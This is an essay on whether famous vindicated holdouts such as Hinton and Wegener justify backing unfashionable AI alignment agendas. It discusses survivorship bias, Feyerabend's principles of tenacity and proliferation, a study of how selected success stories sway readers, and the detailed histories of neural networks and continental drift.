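# Vindicated holdouts, failed long projects such as Cyc, and the base rate for unfashionable alignment research

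## The argument from vindicated holdouts and the cases it leaves out

A holdout is a researcher or group that keeps to an approach after most of the field has rejected or abandoned it. A holdout is vindicated when the field later accepts, on evidence, the main claim the holdout defended. Fame, grants and useful by-products do not count on their own, since many people who were wrong have had all of them. The best-known recent case is the small group that kept working on neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, while most artificial intelligence researchers pursued other approaches. Geoffrey Hinton, a member of that group, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The headline of the Nobel Prize's interview *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) is a remark about those years: "Everybody else said this was a ridiculous thing to study."

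People with unpopular ideas like to cite cases of this kind, including some who work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Nobody has settled how to do that for systems much more capable than people. Several alignment agendas (long-term research plans) compete for staff and money, and supporters of a small one can always point to Hinton and suggest that the same is happening again. The strength of that comparison depends on the base rate of vindication, the share of all holdouts of a given kind who turn out to be right, which cannot be worked out from the famous cases.

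### What makes an alignment agenda unfashionable

Here, an agenda is unfashionable if few researchers work on it, few funders pay for it and the large AI companies do not hire for it. An agenda can meet this definition whether or not it is mistaken.

The clearest current example is agent foundations, mathematical research on what it is to be a goal-directed reasoner that aims to make advanced AI understandable and safe. It was close to the centre of the tiny early alignment community. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, writes in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that alignment research began to move toward a more pragmatic and empirical approach around the time of OpenAI's founding, studying the kind of system that companies were already building. Most of the field went that way, but a few theorists kept working on agent foundations, which makes them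 holdouts.

Some of their critics doubt that theory will help. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts that alignment will go the same way. Others think existing methods will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in the field because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

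The theorists reply that approaches become popular because they are easier to work on. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under the streetlight because the light is better there. If he is right, the number of researchers working on an approach is weak evidence that the solution lies there. But we would expect members of any shrinking school to believe this, whether or not it was true.

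### The holdout argument

Put as carefully as its supporters could wish, the holdout argument runs like this:

1. Approaches that most of a field had rejected or left have sometimes proved right, and some of the gains were very large.
2. At the time, the field's own judgement did not reliably separate those approaches from the ones that failed.
3. Without people who kept working on them, the gains would have come much later or not at all.
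4. The approaches that most alignment researchers now favour may fail. That failure could be extremely costly, and keeping a few people on something else is cheap by comparison.

Therefore the field should keep some researchers on unfashionable approaches.

The conclusion is modest enough that someone who thinks any particular holdout is probably wrong can accept it. In conversation, people often make a much stronger claim, such as "they laughed at Hinton and now they are laughing at us, so we are probably right", which the argument does not support.

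Ngo is a thoughtful supporter of this argument. The opening post of *What just happened?* describes scientific progress as developing new concepts that replace an old way of seeing a subject, and adds that the quality of such work "is often hard to evaluate at the time". A commenter objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo asked in reply whether the commenter would have said the same about physics before Newton, life before Darwin or mathematical thought before Turing. People working on a confusing subject cannot easily tell whether it is messy or just not yet understood, and in many fields the assumption that it was messy has proved wrong.

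That last point has some force. But Newton, Darwin and Turing are on the list because each of them found a short theory. Judging the odds of finding one would also require counting the people who looked for a short theory of their subject and never found it, and hardly anyone can name ten of them. Ngo concedes that not every field has turned out to have a short theory. In the same discussion, an early contributor to agent foundations was even less enthusiastic, describing it as an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems now in development.

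A different version of the argument needs no heroes. AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved into alignment, calls its strategy "many shots on goal". In AE Studio's *The Neglected Approaches Approach* there is a small model of it. Suppose there are n neglected approaches, each with an independent chance p of being crucial. The chance that at least one of them is crucial is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

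If p is 1%, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is about 63% with a hundred approaches and more than 99% with a thousand. So the case for backing neglected work can hold even when the success rate is very low, but it depends on how low. With a hundred approaches, the chance falls to just under 10% if p is 0.1%, and to about 1% if p is 0.01%. The 1% in AE Studio's model is an illustration, not an estimate from past cases. The assumption of independence also makes these figures too high, because approaches that share a wrong idea about how AI works will tend to fail together. And as a commenter noted, some approaches are neglected for a good reason.

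### Tenacity and proliferation

Much of the philosophical backing for keeping unpopular theories alive goes back to Paul Feyerabend's *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). The essay attacks Thomas Kuhn's description of mature science as long stretches of work inside one accepted framework, with serious rivals appearing only in a crisis. Feyerabend thought that science always has rival theories and needs them, and he named two principles.

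Tenacity is the advice to choose, from a number of theories, the one that promises the most fruitful results, and to stick to it even if it meets considerable difficulties. One good reason to do this is that theories develop, and a later version may explain the facts that contradicted the first. Another is that experiments go wrong, and sorting them out takes time. Physicists needed about twenty-five years to account for the anomalies in D. C. Miller's repetition of the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. The most important reason, for Feyerabend, is that testing one theory means relying on others. An astronomer who wanted to test Copernicus needed assumptions about the Earth's atmosphere, how moving bodies behave and how a telescope affects what the eye sees. All of those were unlikely to improve in the same decade as the theory of the planets. A conflict with observation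 may therefore mean only that a new theory does not yet fit with the rest of science.

If awkward facts are not enough to remove a theory, it is hard to see how anyone ever gets rid of a bad one. The solution is other theories that make the difficulties stand out and promise a way past them. This is the reason for proliferation, the practice of inventing and working out rivals even when the accepted view seems fully justified. The essay's example is nineteenth-century physics, which had a mechanical picture of the world, a separate theory of heat and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell, each inconsistent with the others. According to Feyerabend, the conflicts among them brought classical physics down. Oliveira insists in *The Cosmological Divergent Proliferation in Feyerabend's Pluralism* that the two principles belong together. New theories are of little use if nobody stays with any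 of them long enough to find out what it can do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, the purpose of having many theories was to maximise the chances of falsifying the existing ones. A rival theory can therefore be useful even if it is false. A holdout whose own theory fails may still have found a flaw in other people's theories, and a count of vindications would leave that out.

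Tenacity is much less help to a holdout deciding whether to go on. Someone who is about to be proved right and someone who never will be can both argue that the theory may improve, the experiment may be faulty, or the neighbouring sciences may be behind. In a University of Toronto Mississauga profile, *As his public stature grows*, Hinton advised young researchers to ignore conventional thinking and persevere until they know they're wrong. The advice is sensible, but a clever person with a flexible theory can go an entire career without concluding that they're wrong.

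Feyerabend also wrote about proliferation as though it cost nothing, and thought that science did not need to suppress any idea, however outlandish. But pursuing an idea takes more than tolerating it, because someone has to pay the researchers' salaries. The alignment company Conjecture encountered this problem on a small scale with Refine, an incubator meant to produce researchers with new approaches rather than more recruits for the existing ones. Refine ran one cohort in 2022. Conjecture's *What I learned running Refine* then announced that no more were planned for the foreseeable future, partly because fully pursuing the original aim would have required more effort.

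### How memory distorts the base rate

Cicero tells a story about Diagoras, a Greek reputed to be an atheist. A friend showed him the pictures in a temple on Samothrace, given by sailors who had prayed during storms and survived, and asked how he could still doubt that the gods cared about people. Diagoras replied that the sailors who drowned had not put up any pictures.

The friend's mistake is survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members who are still visible because they succeeded. Scientific holdouts are very easy to misjudge this way because the ones who were right give prize lectures and get biographies. The others retire, their students move to other topics, and after thirty years there may be nothing left but some uncited papers.

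A little algebra shows how large the distortion can be. Let b be the base rate of vindication, r the chance that people remember a vindicated holdout and s the chance that they remember a failed one. Out of N holdouts, bN are vindicated and people remember brN of those. The other (1 − b)N fail, and people remember (1 − b)sN of them. Among all the holdouts anyone remembers, the vindicated share is therefore

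br / (br + (1 − b)s)

Suppose there are 1,000 holdouts, with b = 2%, r = 90% and s = 1%. These figures are invented to show the mechanism. Twenty holdouts are vindicated, and people remember 18 of them. The other 980 fail, and people remember about 10. Even if every remembered case is reported honestly and accurately, someone who goes through the cases they know will count 18 successes in 28 and conclude that holdouts are right about 65% of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

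Selective memory multiplies the true odds of vindication by r/s. In the example, r/s is 90, so true odds of 1 to 49 become apparent odds of 90 to 49. The table holds r at 90% and varies s and the true rate of vindication.

| True base rate | Vindicated share of remembered cases, if people remember 1% of failures | The same, if people remember 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31% | 4% |
| 2% | 65% | 16% |
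| 10% | 91% | 50% |

You can also run the calculation backwards, from the remembered cases to the base rate. If 65% of the holdouts you can think of were right, and people remember failures and successes equally well, the base rate is 65%. If people are nine times as likely to remember a success as a failure, it is about 17%, and at ninety times it is 2%. You cannot tell from the remembered cases alone which of these rates is right, and adding a few more famous names does not help.

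Adding famous failures to the sample doesn't remove the selection bias, because they have been selected too. People remember Cyc, the decades-long attempt to write common sense into a computer by hand, because it was big, long and had a quotable founder. A small group that spent fifteen years on a wrong idea about enzymes is not on anybody's list. So s is an average over very different cases, and well-known failures are no more representative of failed holdouts than laureates are of successful ones. Holdouts whose question is still open can't yet be counted as either successes or failures.

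### Stubbornness as the chosen feature

In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out that people who tell stories about success usually select their examples twice. They leave out the failures, which creates survivorship bias, and then pick successes that share the feature the story is about. In the paper's toy population, four of the five successes shown have the feature, but only six of all seventeen successes have it, and in the population as a whole it is associated with failure.

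For holdouts, the feature is stubbornness. A book about stubborn scientists who succeeded will leave out the stubborn ones who failed. It will also leave out successful scientists who dropped a bad idea after eight months and tried something else, because changing your mind in good time doesn't make much of a story. There may be a great many of these scientists.

Looking only at successes is not always hopeless. By Bayes' theorem,

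P(success | holdout) / P(success) = P(holdout | success) / P(holdout)

so holdouts do better than average exactly when they are more common among successful researchers than among researchers in general. If they made 10% of the major discoveries while being 20% of the researchers, they would be doing half as well as the average. But to use this you need a representative sample of successes and a decent figure for how common holdouts are, and the second may be harder to get than it sounds. Lifchits and colleagues ran into the difficulty with college dropouts, who at least leave records. One article they found gave 57% of American students as not finishing within six years but only 33% as dropping out entirely, and the rate was 43% at community colleges against 2% at Harvard. The answer depends on the reference class, meaning the set of past cases with which one compares the new one. "Researchers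 who stuck to an unpopular approach" is a good deal vaguer than "people who left college".

### What chosen examples do to readers

All this would matter less if readers corrected for it. Lifchits and colleagues tested whether they do, in an experiment whose design and analysis they had registered beforehand. They recruited 1,650 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and focused on the 1,317 who passed the comprehension checks, though the full sample gave similar results. The question was whether college graduates or dropouts are more likely to found a "unicorn", a startup valued at over a billion dollars.

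One group saw a table of five unicorn companies, each listed with a founder who had graduated from college. A second group saw the same companies, each listed with a founder who had dropped out. The researchers had picked companies with a founder of each kind, so Spotify appeared with either Martin Lorentzon, who finished college, or Daniel Ek, who did not. A third group saw no examples. The tables came with no story or theory about why education should matter. The researchers told participants that plenty of examples pointed the other way, and kept in the analysis only those who answered questions showing they understood the examples were one-sided.

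Then everyone bet on an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, with a $1 bonus if the chosen founder's company became a unicorn. The researchers told them that both founders would come from a representative database that excluded the examples.

| Examples shown | Participants | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| None | 460 | 47% | 74% |
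| Five dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49 to 60). Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions, is 1.19, and 0.8 counts as large. Many participants also supplied their own causal explanation, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropping out is a sign of creativity. Among those who wrote one, 85% of the participants who had seen graduates explained why graduates do better, compared with 38% of those who had seen dropouts.

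Participants should have ignored the five examples, because they had agreed that the selection was biased, and a biased selection of five shows only that such founders exist. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing a selection is biased, and even saying so, does not stop people from being swayed by it. Introducing a list of vindicated scientists with "of course these are the famous ones" probably does little to prevent the list from swaying readers.

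It is less certain how far the result applies to scientists and funders. The participants were online workers who, on average, had no strong view beforehand; the group shown no examples split almost evenly. Very little money was at stake, since either choice had a 1 in 500 chance of winning the dollar. A forced choice between two options can also make a small change of mind look large, although the confidence ratings suggest that this was not the main explanation. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the average was 45 after graduate examples and −21 after dropout examples.

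The dropout is this experiment's closest match to the maverick scientist, and the dropout examples moved bets by only 15 points relative to the group that saw no examples (h = 0.31), while the graduate examples moved them by 40 (h = 0.88). People may be harder to persuade of the unconventional story. Lifchits and colleagues expect real success stories to work better than their bare tables, because real ones have characters and a plot and usually come without a warning. That seems likely, but they did not measure it. They also did not test grant reviewers, who may know of a dozen failed programmes in their own field and discount success stories accordingly. Because the experiment measured what readers believe, it cannot show whether dropouts start better companies or how often holdouts are right.

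### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Even if holdouts are usually wrong, it doesn't follow that supporting them is a mistake. Whether they are usually wrong is a question about b, which we could in principle answer from history. Whether supporting some of them is a mistake also depends on what the support costs, what a success would be worth, whether the work would have gone on without the support, and what a failed programme leaves behind for others. At a base rate of 2%, a funder who backs fifty holdouts should expect about forty-nine of them to be wrong. That could be money well spent or badly wasted, depending on these other factors.

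Even if holdouts were right most of the time, funding them could be pointless, because the rest of the field might have reached the same result a year later by another method.

The distinction also changes what an individual holdout can reasonably say. A researcher can rationally spend ten years on an agenda they give one chance in fifty, provided that success would be valuable enough and few others are trying. But they cannot cite Hinton's career as a reason to think the chance is better than that. Critics may be fair in citing Cyc to lower somebody's estimate of the odds, but Cyc does not show that the field would be better off if nobody worked on unpopular agendas.

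## Neural networks: a minority programme that won

The familiar history of neural networks is right about the ending, but much of the rest is wrong or half right. In that version, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that neural networks could do nothing interesting, the field gave up on them, and a handful of believers around Hinton worked on in obscurity until they won an image-recognition contest in 2012. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) is a good source for the early years. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved at a time when nobody knew how the story would end.

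### What one layer of weights cannot do

A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has a weight, which is a number. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers supply examples with the right answers, and a procedure adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, so nobody writes rules for the task. The rival approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules for a computer to manipulate.

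Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University built the best-known early network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. A grid of inputs fed a layer of "association units" through fixed connections, and only the weights from those units to the output could change. Rosenblatt's training procedure was guaranteed to find weights that would do a task if any existed, but this did not establish which tasks had such weights.

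A very small task that has none is exclusive-or. There are two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and the output should be on when exactly one input is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, a single output unit would need

w₁ > t, w₂ > t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t and t ≥ 0

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the third condition.

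Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, developed a general theory of this kind of failure two years before their book *Perceptrons*. They defined the order of a task as the smallest k for which a perceptron can do it with association units that each receive signals from at most k points of the grid. If the order is low, the machine can judge a whole picture by adding up evidence from small pieces, which was the attraction of the design. Recognising a convex shape, for instance, has an order of at most three.

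Parity, the question of whether the number of lit points is odd, is the worst case. Suppose the grid has n points and no association unit receives signals from more than k of them. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so we can average the weights over every rearrangement of the grid without changing any answer. The weighted sum is then a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of lit points. To give the right answers, it must be above the threshold when m is odd and below it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times between 0 and n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n. Some unit must therefore receive signals from the entire grid, which removes the advantage of combining local evidence. Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed k is enough to tell whether a figure is all in one piece.

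These theorems still hold, but they concern machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves exclusive-or. Each input connects to the output with a weight of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output. With one input on, the total is 1 and the output switches on, while with both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off.

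Network researchers already knew this. According to Olazaran, they knew by the early 1960s that hidden units would help, but had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert also knew that hidden units would help, and their 1967 paper describes a two-layer machine that computes parity neatly. In their 1969 book, they offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" on whether deeper networks would keep the perceptron's virtues, and called for research to confirm or reject it. Later accounts made it hard to separate their correct proof about simple machines from their incorrect guess about complicated ones.

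Neural network research also shrank for reasons other than the book. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved into signal processing by the mid-1960s and did well there with antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its Minos network in 1966, turned to symbolic AI and built the robot Shakey. Rosenblatt carried on until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but an official at the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, told Olazaran that he had failed to attract larger grants well before *Perceptrons* came out. Bottou (2017), who wrote the foreword to a reissue of the book, thinks the question should be what Minsky and Papert understood that network researchers had missed, not whether the book killed the research.

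Widrow and the Shakey group dropped an idea that was not working and succeeded at something else. The idea worked forty years later, but that does not make their decision less sensible.

### Training the hidden units

The answer to the training problem was backpropagation. Hinton and his colleagues did not discover the basic idea, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out, but they made it popular. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in *Nature*, in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986). The method needs units whose output rises along a smooth curve instead of jumping at a threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. Training repeats four steps:

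1. Feed in an example and compute the signals layer by layer up to the output.
2. Measure the error E, for example as half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the right answers.
3. Work backwards from the output to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces E.

Hidden units had been the difficulty because the examples give the right answer for the output and nothing for the units in between. The chain rule of calculus fills the gap. Let yᵢ be the signal from unit i, and let δⱼ be the rate at which E changes with the total input to unit j. Then E changes with the weight from i to j at the rate δⱼyᵢ, and for a hidden unit

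δⱼ = f′(sⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ

Here sⱼ is the total input to unit j, f′(sⱼ) is the slope of the unit's response curve at that point, and the sum runs over the units k that j sends signals to. Each layer's δ values depend on those of the layer above, so one backward pass through the network computes them all.

Hidden units trained with this method come to represent useful features of the task that nobody specified. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer account of the method, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) observe that networks without hidden units tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs. Exclusive-or requires the opposite, because "both on" must give the same output as "both off", which differs from it in two inputs, but a different output from "one on", which differs from it in only one.

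The early demonstrations were tiny. A network learned exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four possible cases. Another learned parity for four inputs after 2,825 passes through sixteen patterns, or 45,200 presentations. In a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert wrote that nobody could tell whether that was a good or bad result without knowing why it took so many trials. The objection was fair, because the procedure can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, and nobody had a theory of how training time would grow with the size of the problem. Rumelhart and colleagues could answer only that their simulations had made them optimistic.

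### A boom between two lean periods

Neural networks became fashionable after 1986, though this is often left out of the usual story. Olazaran cites a count in which the research community grew from about 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A conference in San Diego drew 1,500 people in 1987, and its successor drew 2,200. DARPA, the American military research agency, put $33 million into a 28-month programme. By the end of 1990 there were about 300 vendors of neural-network products. At a meeting in Utah in 1986, Widrow heard a speaker credit him with a result from 1963 and had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew him.

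Neural networks had some successes in this period, well before 2012. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in a summer, learned to pronounce English text. It reached 95% accuracy on its 1,024 training words and 78% on a further passage by the same speaker, though DECtalk, a commercial product with hand-written rules, still did better. In 1989 a backgammon network beat all the other programs at a computer olympiad in London, and Yann LeCun and colleagues applied backpropagation to handwritten American postcodes. According to LeCun's later account, a descendant of that postcode system was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s. But reading digits is a narrow task, and success at it did not settle whether the approach would work on ordinary photographs.

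Neural networks therefore went through two lean periods, with a boom between them. The first lasted from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. The approach was already in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work in 1972, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. The second ran from some time in the 1990s to about 2010. A commentary in Communications of the ACM describes an inside joke from those years that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was a negative predictor of acceptance at NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a conference that began during the boom. The joke doesn't show how often such papers were rejected, but it had some basis. As late as the early 2010s, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

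### How isolated Hinton was

The insecure part of Hinton's career came at the start. *Curriculum Vitae* (Hinton, 2024) lists a research fellowship, a visiting scholarship, a job at a psychology unit in Cambridge and a visiting assistant professorship between the end of his doctoral studies in 1975 and the autumn of 1982. He then held regular faculty posts, first at Carnegie Mellon and, from 1987, as a full professor at Toronto.

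People were also willing to listen to him. He spoke at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Minsky and Papert worked, in 1980, 1983, 1985 and 1986. During the second lean period he published in *Science*, became a fellow of the Royal Society and founded a neuroscience unit at University College London. He lists nineteen invited talks for 2000 alone, including one to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

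A CV leaves out rejected papers and failed grant applications, so it cannot show that any of this was easy. Hinton was also about the best placed of the holdouts, and a doctoral student who chose neural networks in 2002 was taking a much bigger risk. But Hinton had a chair, a Royal Society fellowship and nineteen invitations in a year. He was an eminent scientist whose main idea most of his field thought unpromising, which is a more comfortable position than most holdouts have.

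Some of the support came from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Hinton says he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship, which let him pursue his research alongside his teaching. His CV shows that the fellowship lasted until 1998 and resumed in 2004. That year he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng and Ruslan Salakhutdinov (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

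Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has an interest in crediting this success to its patient funding. The funding probably did help a scattered minority to meet, train students and keep going. It is harder to say how much later the breakthrough would have come without CIFAR, because not all the holdouts depended on it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, outside the CIFAR circle, was winning image-recognition contests with deep networks in 2011.

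### The 2012 result and the help from outside

The computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues assembled ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, programs trained on about 1.2 million pictures, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per picture, and its score was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network.

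| 2012 ImageNet contest | Error rate with five guesses |
|---|---|
| Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

The winner made about 42% fewer errors than the next-best entry. The commentary in Communications of the ACM, written from the viewpoint of mainstream computer vision, acknowledges that specialists had not believed until then that networks could compete with hand-designed features. The test was unusually clean because the critics' own methods were in the same contest, on the same pictures.

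The core of the method was old by then. Backpropagation had been well known for 26 years, and the network's convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, closely resembled those in LeCun's digit reader. Newer tricks included a simpler response curve, which sped up training, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples.

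The larger change was in scale. NETtalk had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, or about 18,000 connections between layers. The 2012 network had 60 million adjustable parameters, more than three thousand times as many. Graphics processors, which chip companies had developed mainly for video games, made training it practical, and Li's team had labelled enough pictures to train it on. The holdouts produced neither the processors nor the labelled pictures, but they had kept working on a method that could use both, and they had people who knew how to make it work.

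The timing of neural networks' success was therefore partly luck. If fast processors and large labelled datasets had arrived twenty years later, many of the same researchers would have retired still believing in neural networks and been remembered as people who could not give up an idea from the 1980s, even though their persistence would have been no more or less reasonable.

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for developing deep learning (Farrow, 2019, *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*). Hinton also shared a Nobel Prize with John Hopfield in 2024. By then, neural networks had taken over speech recognition and machine translation. AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, AlphaFold had predicted protein structures with great accuracy, and ChatGPT had brought large language models to the general public. After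 these successes, nobody seriously disputes that large networks trained on examples can do things that most AI researchers once thought needed hand-written knowledge.

Hinton had claimed more than that. In a 1992 *Scientific American* article that Sandusky quotes, he predicted that research on learning in artificial networks would eventually "converge on the methods discovered by evolution". He thought that many facts about the brain would then suddenly make sense and many new applications would become feasible. The applications came, but the convergence that was his reason for expecting them is much more doubtful, since neuroscientists still argue about whether the brain does anything like backpropagation.

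### The losing bets inside the winning camp

The term "neural networks" covers many different proposals, and their supporters disagreed about which would work. According to the commentary in Communications of the ACM, supporters put much of their effort during the second lean period into unsupervised techniques, which learn from data without labels. These had little success on the problems the field cared about, and the network that won in 2012 learned from labelled pictures instead.

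Hinton's publications illustrate how many bets one holdout can make. The table below compares three of his favourites with three approaches that did better.

| Approach | The idea | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machines (Hinton and colleagues, from 1985) | Units switch on and off at random, and training makes the patterns they produce resemble the data | Still of interest to physicists and some machine-learning researchers, but not the basis of today's large systems |
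| Deep belief nets (Hinton and colleagues, from 2006) | Train a deep network one layer at a time, mostly without labels | Helped to revive interest in deep networks; researchers largely dropped them once they could train all the layers together |
| Capsules (Hinton and colleagues, prominently from 2017) | Groups of units represent a part of an object together with its position and angle | A modest research literature, but no major system |
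| Long short-term memory (Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) | A network with a memory reads a sequence one step at a time | Ran much speech and translation software in the 2010s, then lost most language work to the transformer, a 2017 design |
| Convolutional networks (LeCun and colleagues, 1989) | Apply the same weights at every position in an image | Won in 2012 and remain common in image processing |
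| Mixtures of experts (Robert Jacobs, Hinton and colleagues, 1991) | Send each input to a few specialised parts of a network | Common in large language models, after a 2017 revival in which Hinton took part |

Hinton, one of the ablest people in the field, spent years on each of the top three bets in the table, but none became the main route to success. The Nobel committee singled out the Boltzmann machine when it honoured him, which shows how loosely a prize can be connected to the methods that succeeded. A paper on mixtures of experts, which were never his main cause, proved very useful 25 years later.

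Some of the verdicts are less clear than a table makes them look. Deep belief nets failed as a method, but the hope behind them, that networks could learn most of what they need without labels, looks much better now that language models get most of their training from predicting the next piece of ordinary, unlabelled text. Capsules are part of Hinton's even longer effort to work out how a network should represent wholes and their parts. He published on this in 1990 and again in 2022, and the effort may yet succeed.

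Others had the right general idea but got little credit for it. Schmidhuber complains in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun left out Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a working way to train deep networks in 1965 and described one with eight layers in 1971. Schmidhuber has a stake in arguments about credit, but the dates count against any claim that nobody could train deep networks before 1986. Ivakhnenko's method did not become the standard one, and most people who know the story of Hinton's persistence have never heard of him.

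One cannot estimate a success rate from six well-known approaches, but neural networks show how much any such rate depends on what one counts. They are one vindicated holdout if the whole research programme counts as a single case, but a few large successes among a great many failures, often by the same people, if each proposal is counted separately.

Hinton believed for fifty years that intelligence could come from networks that learn, but he repeatedly changed his mind about how they should learn. His belief was broad enough that he could keep it while giving up nearly every method he tried. An alignment researcher with a similarly broad commitment can reasonably see some similarity between their position and his. For a researcher whose agenda depends on one particular piece of mathematics, the Boltzmann machine is a closer comparison than neural networks as a whole.

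## Continental drift, stomach ulcers and mRNA: how lonely the famous holdouts were

For most of the years when his field doubted neural networks, Hinton had a professorship, funding and a circle of people who agreed with him. Three other cases come up almost as often. Alfred Wegener proposed that continents move, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most peptic ulcers (sores in the stomach or just below it) to a bacterium, and Katalin Karikó helped turn messenger RNA into a medicine. These four scientists were all right about something important, but they fit the rest of the usual story to varying degrees. In that story, the experts scoff at a lone researcher and admit their mistake decades later.

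### Wegener and the moving continents

In January 1912, Wegener was a 31-year-old German meteorologist who had been reading geology seriously for about four months. That month he told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that today's continents are pieces of a single land mass that broke up and drifted apart.

Wegener's argument began with a contradiction in the geology of his time. Geologists explained the very similar fossils found in places such as Brazil and Gabon by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk. But gravity measurements suggested that continents float on denser material, which would have kept a land bridge from sinking to the sea floor. Wegener concluded that the continents themselves must have moved. South America and Africa also fit together well, especially when matched along the edges of their underwater slopes instead of their coastlines.

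Wegener's best evidence came from an ice age about 280 million years ago. Its glaciers left debris and scratched rock in Australia, South Africa, India and South America, but no confirmed trace in the north. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have had to cover most of the southern hemisphere. Wegener's reconstruction placed the deposits close together around the South Pole. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this explanation impressed even his critics.

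The critics' best objection was that nothing Wegener proposed could move a continent. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes land away from the poles and that the pull of the sun and moon drags the Americas westward. Brooklyn College's *Plate Tectonics* explains that scientists found the force from rotation to be much too weak. The tidal force is also too weak. Wegener dated the split between Greenland and Europe so recently that the two should have been separating by about two metres a year, which is at least a hundred times the real rate. Early editions of his book also relied on a wrong figure for melting points, which made the rock beneath the continents seem softer than it is.

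The historian Naomi Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, disputes the common explanation that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. She also doubts that they were unready for a new theory or dismissed Wegener for being an outsider or a German. Some were openly unhappy with the existing theories. In 1921 Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". By the late 1920s, Oreskes writes, people associated drift as much with John Joly and Arthur Holmes as with Wegener. Holmes had suggested that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock below the continents, which is much closer to the modern view. The calculations against Wegener's forces therefore did not show that continents stay still.

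Wegener also had a predecessor in the American geologist Frank Taylor, who published a theory of moving continents in 1910. Wegener discussed Taylor's theory in a paragraph at the start of each of his 1912 papers.

New measurements settled the matter. Many rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed, so researchers can use rocks of a known age to work out where the magnetic pole then lay relative to their continent. Between 1954 and 1960 they did this for several continents, and the results made sense only if the continents had moved relative to one another. Studies of the ocean floor followed, and by about 1970 most geologists accepted plate tectonics, in which continents ride on large moving plates. Frankel calls the dispute a "sixty year debate" in *The Continental Drift Controversy*.

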